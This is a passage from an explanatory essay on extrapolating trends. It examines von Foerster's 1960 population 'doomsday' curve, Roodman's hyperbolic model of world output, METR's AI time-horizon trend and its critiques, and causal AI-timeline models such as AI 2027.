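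The real growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. The formula's annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7% in 1968. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), real growth peaked that year at 2.1% and had halved by 2020. The formula's rate passed 2.1% at about the start of 1980, so by then at the latest, it was growing faster than the real population. This didn't show in the population totals for another 15 years because the real population had earlier got ahead of the formula. In 1987, the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

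The same relationship can be used to check a forecast like this one, because dividing 0.99 by the current growth rate gives the number of years until the singularity. If the hyperbola were right, the predicted date would be the same whichever year the calculation was done. The calculation gave 47 years in 1968, which put the singularity in 2015, and about 94 years in 2020, which put it after 2110.

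Von Foerster and his colleagues gave an error of 5.5 years either way, so they couldn't have known the day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) that the exact date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Even the range from 2021 to 2032 was far too narrow, because it allowed for errors in fitting the hyperbola but not for the chance that population growth would stop following it.

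### Forecast or warning?

The paper may not have been meant as a forecast. Its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. Holding it there would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The paper mentions proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe in an infinite population.

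Writing in *Science* in 2026, Javier Birchenall reviewed the paper's successes and eventual failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha thought the larger point was that past data can't be used to predict a system that adapts.

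The paper concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with the population for at least three more generations. It also says that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It would be strange to calculate this if the curve were only a joke, so the authors probably took the curve seriously, but not the infinite population it predicted. Critics wrote in quickly. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two batches of letters that *Science* published in 1961, followed in 1962 by an article in which the authors distinguished "projections" from "forecasts".

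The model still fails if the paper is read as a warning. A warning is a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, like the CDC's Ebola scenario. Nobody built a worldwide peoplo-stat, yet the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, close to what von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for. Some governments restricted births, most drastically China's, but fertility also fell in many countries that never did.

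### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had a plausible reason for their formula. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth, and fruit flies in a milk bottle follow something like a logistic curve. But they argued that because people communicate, a larger human population can cooperate more effectively against nature and so may grow faster.

The economist Michael Kremer developed this into a model of growth in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. The model relies on many people being able to use the same idea at once. If one farmer copies another's better plough, both can use the design, so a single invention can raise output everywhere.

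A simple version of the model has three assumptions. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and output is

Y = A × P^α

Here P is the population, A is the level of technology, and α is between 0 and 1. The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Whenever people have more than they need to survive, more of their children live, and the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Output per person, A × P^(α − 1), therefore stays constant, which means that

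growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Finally, everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage. The growth rate of A is then proportional to the number of people, say g × P. Putting this into the previous line gives

dP/dt = g/(1 − α) × P²

This is the growth rule with p = 2. Its solution is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, almost exactly the 0.99 from the 1960 fit.

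Kremer tested a more flexible version of the model on population estimates going back a million years. Up to 1960, he found that the percentage growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. The model predicts a power of 1, so the match is rough.

### The link that broke

In the loop, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. The second link stopped holding as incomes rose well above subsistence and couples had fewer children instead of more. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that modern production rewards education, so parents choose to invest more in fewer children. Cohen similarly criticizes von Foerster's 1960 paper for not allowing for people choosing smaller families.

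Population growth slowed while people were getting richer, and the world didn't run out of food or space, as people at the time had feared it would. A forecaster who had added a ceiling based on food or space would have set it at the wrong level and been wrong about why growth slowed.

People kept having ideas and output kept growing, but much of the gain went into higher incomes instead of larger populations. If new ideas depend on output more than on population, because output pays for schools, laboratories and machines, the feedback loop between ideas and output might still operate in the economy as a whole.

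### From people to output

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tested this possibility. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. Without its random part, his equation is

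dY/dt = s·Y^(1 + B) + δ·Y

The first term represents the output that people reinvest in producing more, and it follows the same growth rule as before, with p = 1 + B. The second term represents outside influences such as wear and tear. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which is weaker feedback than in the population formula but still leads to a singularity.

Roodman's main innovation is how he treats chance. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve, but in his model random shocks have lasting effects, as they do in a random walk. A plague that delays the invention of the wheel, for instance, also delays whatever depends on wheels. He illustrates this with 20 simulated histories that all start from the real figure for 10,000 BCE. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one of them, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

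Infinity remained nearly certain in Roodman's model, although he had hoped that adding chance would make it avoidable. Starting from the real output of 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for the singularity, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model's probability that the singularity never comes is about 1 in 10^69.

That number is valid only if the model is right. Roodman points out that his simulations allow for random shocks and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the chance that the equation has the wrong form. The 5.5-year error range in the 1960 paper also left out that chance.

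Unlike von Foerster and his colleagues, he also ran hindcasts. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he calculated the real figure's percentile in the model's range of predictions. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, in no particular order. But 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among 14 independent ones is only about 1%. The last four results, all since 1990, were low. The industrial revolution was therefore more sudden, and recent growth slower, than the model can easily explain.

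The years since 2019 continue this pattern. Roodman also drew a simple hyperbola through the data, without shocks, which puts the world economy at about $130 trillion by 2026. The economy would have had to grow by more than 8% a year from its 2019 level to reach that, but it grew by about 3%. This doesn't refute the full model, which allows for slow periods, but growth has not yet accelerated as a singularity in the 2040s would require.

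Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal prediction of infinite output. He thinks output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He adds that economists find acceleration easier to explain than steady growth. In standard models where output feeds back into every input, including technology, growth either speeds up or dies away. It stays constant only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a constant rate.

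### How much do we know about 10,000 BCE?

Most of the 12,000-year population series is guesswork, though it is far longer than Korzekwa's series of three crashes. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE and concluded that they all seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. The standard estimates put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. If we raise only the middle figure by half, the acceleration disappears:

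| Population in 1 CE | Doubling time before 1 CE | Doubling time from 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

An error of that size is quite possible. Roodman uses an uncertainty range of ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, which reduces the problem but can't correct an error shared by all the sources. Different authors' estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because many authors copied or adjusted each other's figures.

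Income estimates are worse. For dates before 1500 that lack one, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death killed much of Europe's population. Historians think European incomes rose after the plague.

Garfinkel also offers a rival explanation, that growth may have sped up once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, without any long hyperbolic trend before it. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had proposed a version with several phases, which described two million years of output as a sum of exponentials, with toolmaking, farming and industry taking over in turn. Hanson's model doesn't rule out another acceleration, and he suggested that output might double in a matter of days in the next phase. But anyone who tries to date that phase has only three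 earlier ones to work from.

One commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts much of the criticism of the ancient data but still prefers a model of continuous acceleration. The commenter argues that the figures since 1500, which are the most reliable, show growth speeding up over several centuries, and that a few separate exponentials fit this pattern badly. The commenter also objects that a model with separate phases needs more adjustable parameters, but concedes that it more easily explains the slow growth of recent decades.

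Roodman replied in the comments on the same essay that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. A singularity requires only that B is above zero, and 0.55 is well above it. This is a fair mathematical point, but it doesn't answer the objection about data, because the estimate of 0.55 relies on the same ancient figures. If the industrial revolution was a one-off, a hyperbola fitted across it would still give a positive B and a meaningless singularity date.

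### Could automation repair the loop?

People who still expect a growth explosion can make their case without relying on the ancient data. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the feedback between ideas and people, together with the later fall in births, explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. For most of history, a richer world could produce more workers as well as more capital and technology. After births fell, extra output no longer led to more people.

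AI could replace the missing link between more output and more researchers. If machines can do the work of researchers, a richer economy can build more of these machines, which will produce more ideas and therefore more output. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes this argument for advanced AI and for digital copies of human minds. He interprets the infinity in Roodman's forecast as the fastest growth possible before some physical limit takes over. He calculates that even an economy that doubled every year could keep growing at that rate for at most about 250 years before the number of atoms in the galaxy limited it.

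This is a better argument than the curve alone, because it identifies what broke in the feedback loop and what could repair it. But it doesn't support the date of 2047. Roodman's estimate of B comes from centuries when the loop depended on people being born, raised and schooled. A loop that depends on chip factories and data centres could be much faster or slower, and the history of world output doesn't measure its strength. Decades of steady growth before the loop is repaired would also delay the singularity.

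### What the 1960 forecast lacked

Von Foerster and his colleagues had two millennia of population data, a curve that fit it closely and a plausible cause for the growth, but they had no separate measurement of how births respond to income. They couldn't infer this from the curve, because most people lived close to subsistence for nearly all of that period. The world totals therefore contained almost no information about how many children richer families would have.

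That information existed elsewhere. France's birth rate had been falling since around 1800, and by the 1930s women in several western European countries were having about two children each. By 1960 the baby boom had partly reversed this decline, and falling death rates in poorer countries were making the world population grow faster than ever, which made the exceptions easy to overlook.

In their 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues recognised that their mechanism has a limited range, but only in the past. Extended backwards, their formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. Their assumption that people turn extra output into extra children also had limits, and the richest countries had already passed them. Those countries' records couldn't have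 shown when the rest of the world would follow, but they were a good reason to doubt that population would keep growing faster as the world got richer.

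## How well have trend lines forecast AI capabilities?

AI time horizons grow so much faster than populations that the trend lines of early 2025 have already had a serious test.

### From test results to a trend line

METR first gives each of its tasks a length. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set, it had no reliable human time and used an expert's figure instead. AI models then attempt each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

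log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time is

h / 4^(1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The actual results are less smooth than the curve. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

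METR then plots the logarithms of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption.

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. The doubling time for the newest models seemed closer to four months, but there were only a few of them.

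### Two forecasts from March 2025

The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Over those 20 months, the two rates from 2025 give

1 hour × 2^(20/7) = 7.2 hours

1 hour × 2^(20/4) = 32 hours

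The faster rate was more accurate. It was too high by a factor of 1.2, while the slower one was too low by a factor of 3.7. The table adds three dates in between, with all figures in hours.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's longest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 (GPT-5) |
| November 2025 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
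| November 2026 | 7.2 | 32 | 27 |

Nobody knew in March 2025 which rate would hold. METR's range was one to four doublings a year, which implied a time horizon of 3 to 100 hours by November 2026. By August the evidence was somewhat better. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon to 20 November 2026 gives about 26 hours at the 135-day rate and 11 hours at the 210-day rate.

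A longer record usually gives better forecasts, as it did in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. But if the growth rate has changed, the older points pull the fitted slope towards the old rate. That seems to have happened here, since reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and the seven-month line includes more than five years of slower growth before then.

This is one series with one outcome, so it's weak evidence for trusting the newest points in general. Some forecasts that expected even more acceleration did badly. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. A commenter on tdo's post correctly argued in August that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against this curve. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

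### Are the old and new tasks comparable?

The first and last figures in the hindcast come from different sets of tasks. The original set had 170 tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

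The first two sets overlap heavily, so their similar results are less reassuring than agreement between separate sets would be. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both.

The November figures also don't quite fit the old starting point. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, whereas a 3.6-month doubling time would have given 47 hours. A fitted line needn't pass through its last point, and the models of March 2025 may score lower on the new tasks than on the old ones. The mismatch is less than a factor of two, within the usual error of a single estimate.

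It is also too small to correct the seven-month forecast, which was already too low on the older tasks. The forecast for February 2026 was 3.0 hours, well below even the bottom of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours. At the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by then. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because the recent pace might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was 40 hours.

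Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post from early March, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

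By late November the longest estimate was 27 hours, close to her original median. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours in another six weeks, still within her January range. The March guess now looks about three times too high, although METR's new tasks may be harder than tasks of the same length that she had in mind.

Cotra's revision was reasonable on the evidence she had. Besides the 12-hour estimate, she cited agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. But a record-breaking estimate is more likely than most to be too high by chance. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was 1.8 times the value on the four-month line, while the best model in November was slightly below the line. Cotra also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

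### When a test runs out of hard tasks

The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. We can't tell from a single estimate this uncertain whether a model is ahead of the trend or behind it.

The horizon is the task length at which a model's fitted success rate is 50%, so METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that to estimate it. By Cotra's count, the set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but give little indication of how long. The interval around the 12-hour estimate therefore extends much further up (a factor of 5.5) than down (a factor of 2.3).

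When there are few hard tasks, the estimated horizon depends more on the shape of the fitted curve, and results on easy tasks affect it in strange ways. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because failures on easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

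A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered the same model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

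In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to make and to time. Also, nobody knows in advance whether going from 10 hours to 100 adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to 10.

### How firm are the horizons and the doubling time?

The figures for how long tasks take humans are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

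METR treats each task's length as exact and ignores failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in task lengths through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in task lengths as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

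This is mostly because the trend line is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon h becomes 2h. Since ln(2h) = ln 2 + ln h, the trend line moves up without getting steeper.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Suppose METR timed one-minute tasks correctly, but the tasks it rated at 1,000 minutes really took 100. Measured growth from 1 to 1,000 minutes would be about 10 doublings, while true growth from 1 to 100 minutes would be about 6.6. The true doubling time would therefore be about 50% longer than the measured one.

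*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, makes the most detailed case for such an error. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR paid to provide human completion times. Witkin argues that using experts would shorten the measured times most on long tasks, which would make the growth curve shallower. He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most of them could not expect to win.

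Other biases make the measured growth too slow. METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which inflates the measured length of short tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks are measured as shorter than they really are, which would also hide some growth. He has asked METR for the data to check this. Until someone does, the 10% figure covers only the errors he could test.

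Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption of METR's, that a task's difficulty for an AI is a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, called a spline, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The spline was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI models. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

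Their versions predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures they tried, mostly because they gave better estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. This affects how we interpret the growth of those years, but it can't explain the recent speed-up, because every horizon in the hindcast table is longer than 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could turn flat or steep again on tasks longer than the current ones. A horizon could then jump or stall even while the underlying ability grew steadily.

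Epoch AI found acceleration on METR's horizons and on two other measures, a general index that combines many benchmarks and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is at the lower end of that range.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. But the three measures that accelerated rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on such tasks directly. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have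 sped up as much in other areas.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

On 21 November 2026, the day after METR's update, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work are far shorter. OpenAI and Google had published data on how well AI performs their own staff's research tasks. Naam compared the 80% horizons in those data with estimates for tasks like METR's, which he made by converting scores on Epoch AI's general index into time horizons. The table shows how many times longer the benchmark or forecast figure was.

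| Compared with | OpenAI's internal work | Google's internal work |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses an estimate of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. According to Naam, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He blames the way researchers build benchmarks, because tasks that a computer can score tend to be tidier than real ones.

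The largest ratios are probably too high. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September is hard to reconcile with METR's own result in November, when the best public model completed tasks of about that length only half the time. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was between a fifth and a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that also holds for the latest models, their 80% horizon is around three to five hours, which is still roughly 13 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

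Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that Epoch AI's index may not be the best measure to convert from, and the mismatch with METR's result supports this objection. Another is that Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data, may be far ahead. That could explain part of the table's last row, but not the first, which compares each company's model with itself.

The remaining objection is that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% reliability overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that shortens the horizon by a factor of about six. But a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Impossible tasks could therefore explain why OpenAI's horizon is short, but not why it grew slowly.

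METR has never presented its horizons as a measure of all work. Its tasks come with clear instructions and need little background, so it compares an eight-hour task to a day's work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths. For its November update, METR also tested judgement directly. It asked AI models to design new evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

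The gap can also go the other way. Cotra thought in March that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software projects. She also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into smaller pieces. If AI agents can manage this division of work, a model with an 80-hour horizon might make progress on projects of almost any size, and we would learn little from further doublings.

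The trend in METR's measure has therefore predicted METR's next results fairly well, at least for anyone who noticed the change of pace. Using it to forecast what AI will do in a company or a laboratory also requires inferring performance at real work from the measure, and the trend line's error bars don't include the errors in that inference.

The gap matters more if it is growing. If horizons on real work stay shorter than on the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, the delay is five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. If horizons on real work grow more slowly, the delay is much longer. Going from OpenAI's 12 minutes to an 80% horizon of 40 hours requires 7.6 doublings, which would take 2.3 years if horizons double every 3.6 months, 4.5 years if they double every seven months, and 7.6 years if they double every year.

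Naam's evidence of slower growth at OpenAI covers only four months, and growth over such short periods varies widely. METR's longest estimate rose 2.5-fold in the three months to February 2026 but only 2.25-fold in the next nine months.

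## What do causal models of AI growth add to a trend line?

A trend line doesn't show why AI systems improve, so it can't show when the reason is about to change. Causal models are meant to include the reason. The best-known one accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used it to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

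The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts in March 2025 from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and another 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% was for doublings that get slower.)

The shrinking doubling times form the same kind of series as the gaps between Korzekwa's car crashes, with a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.174. They add up to

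4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. A first doubling of 4 months would bring this forward to 40 months. The curve is a hyperbola with an exponent q of ln 2 / ln(1/0.9), or about 6.6, so the feedback is weak.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's middle estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was six weeks. The table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon, counting 2,000 working hours as a year and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

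| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two requirements differ by a factor of 80. This changes the forecast by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if doubling times shrink. The choice of curve therefore largely determines the forecast, whatever a superhuman coder is required to do.

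### A model run backwards

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model's code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so even a starting horizon of one nanosecond would give the same date. titotal accepts that a curve with a singularity can be a fair approximation for a while, and the model did switch to another method once the horizon was long enough. The objection is that nobody had measured the 10%. Lifland and Jurkovic gave it a single value with no range of uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

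They did have a reason to expect shorter doublings. A programmer who can handle a one-month project can probably handle a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require new skills. titotal doubts that this applies to AI models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer examples of long projects. The curve also implies growth that is hard to explain. With the model's middle values, the horizon grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, too little time for the supply of chips, data or researchers to change much.

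METR's data weren't enough to tell which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the time horizons of METR's 11 models, and both fitted about equally well. One forecast an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other forecast a few months.

The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which added further acceleration even in the version called exponential. Research speed started at 1.1 times its normal rate and rose to a much higher multiple when the superhuman coder arrived. titotal ran this part backwards and got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research down. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error that explains such low values. They had intended only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, so that it would shrink towards zero in the past, but the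 code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, the correct value is 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error had moved the median forecast by about nine months.

The second method was supposed to start from a logistic curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and reported that changing it made little difference. But they tried only ceilings well above 1.5, the score they were forecasting. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached that score. In any case, the simulation used dates the forecasters chose themselves, which differed a good deal from the fitted ones.

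Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes and corrected several of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that a forecaster should make a best guess about every important factor, including those nobody can measure yet. Lifland agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. A fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, acknowledges that some criticisms were useful in building the next model.

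### From time horizons to working speed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In this model, the time horizon depends on effective compute rather than directly on the date. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software.

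The forecasters still had to choose the time horizon that an automated coder needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new data. He had also cut the required horizon from three years to one, purely on judgement, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, the shorter horizon brings the date forward by about six months.

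By August, the group had concluded that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They add uplift to the full model but also give a version with just three numbers, and the two produce similar dates. The small version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

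5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This gives May 2028. Anyone can see what happens when one of the numbers changes:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | spring 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | autumn 2027 |

A METR study of software developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4, which is probably an overestimate. The whole range of dates in the table therefore comes from disagreement about the current uplift, and a better experiment could reduce that disagreement. This is a strong argument for models with few parameters, because in a large model the same disagreement would be hard to see among dozens of other inputs.

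Adding structure to the model hasn't made the forecasters agree either. The three authors used the same model in August, but their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### When does self-improvement run away?

In all these models, better AI speeds up research, and research produces better AI. As with population growth, this feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee acceleration, because new ideas also get harder to find.

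Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Let R be the total amount of research done so far and S the efficiency of the software. If each doubling of R brings r doublings of S, then S is proportional to R^r. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research per day, so research accumulates in proportion to S:

dR/dt = k·R^r

This is the familiar growth rule with r as the power, so growth is hyperbolic only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of efficiency. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, even though the AI keeps improving itself. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.79 for r = 1.5 and 1.26 for r = 0.75.

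Fixed chips can also limit research directly, because researchers have to test their ideas and the tests use computing power. One simple assumption is that research can never run at more than, say, four times its initial speed. Another is a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

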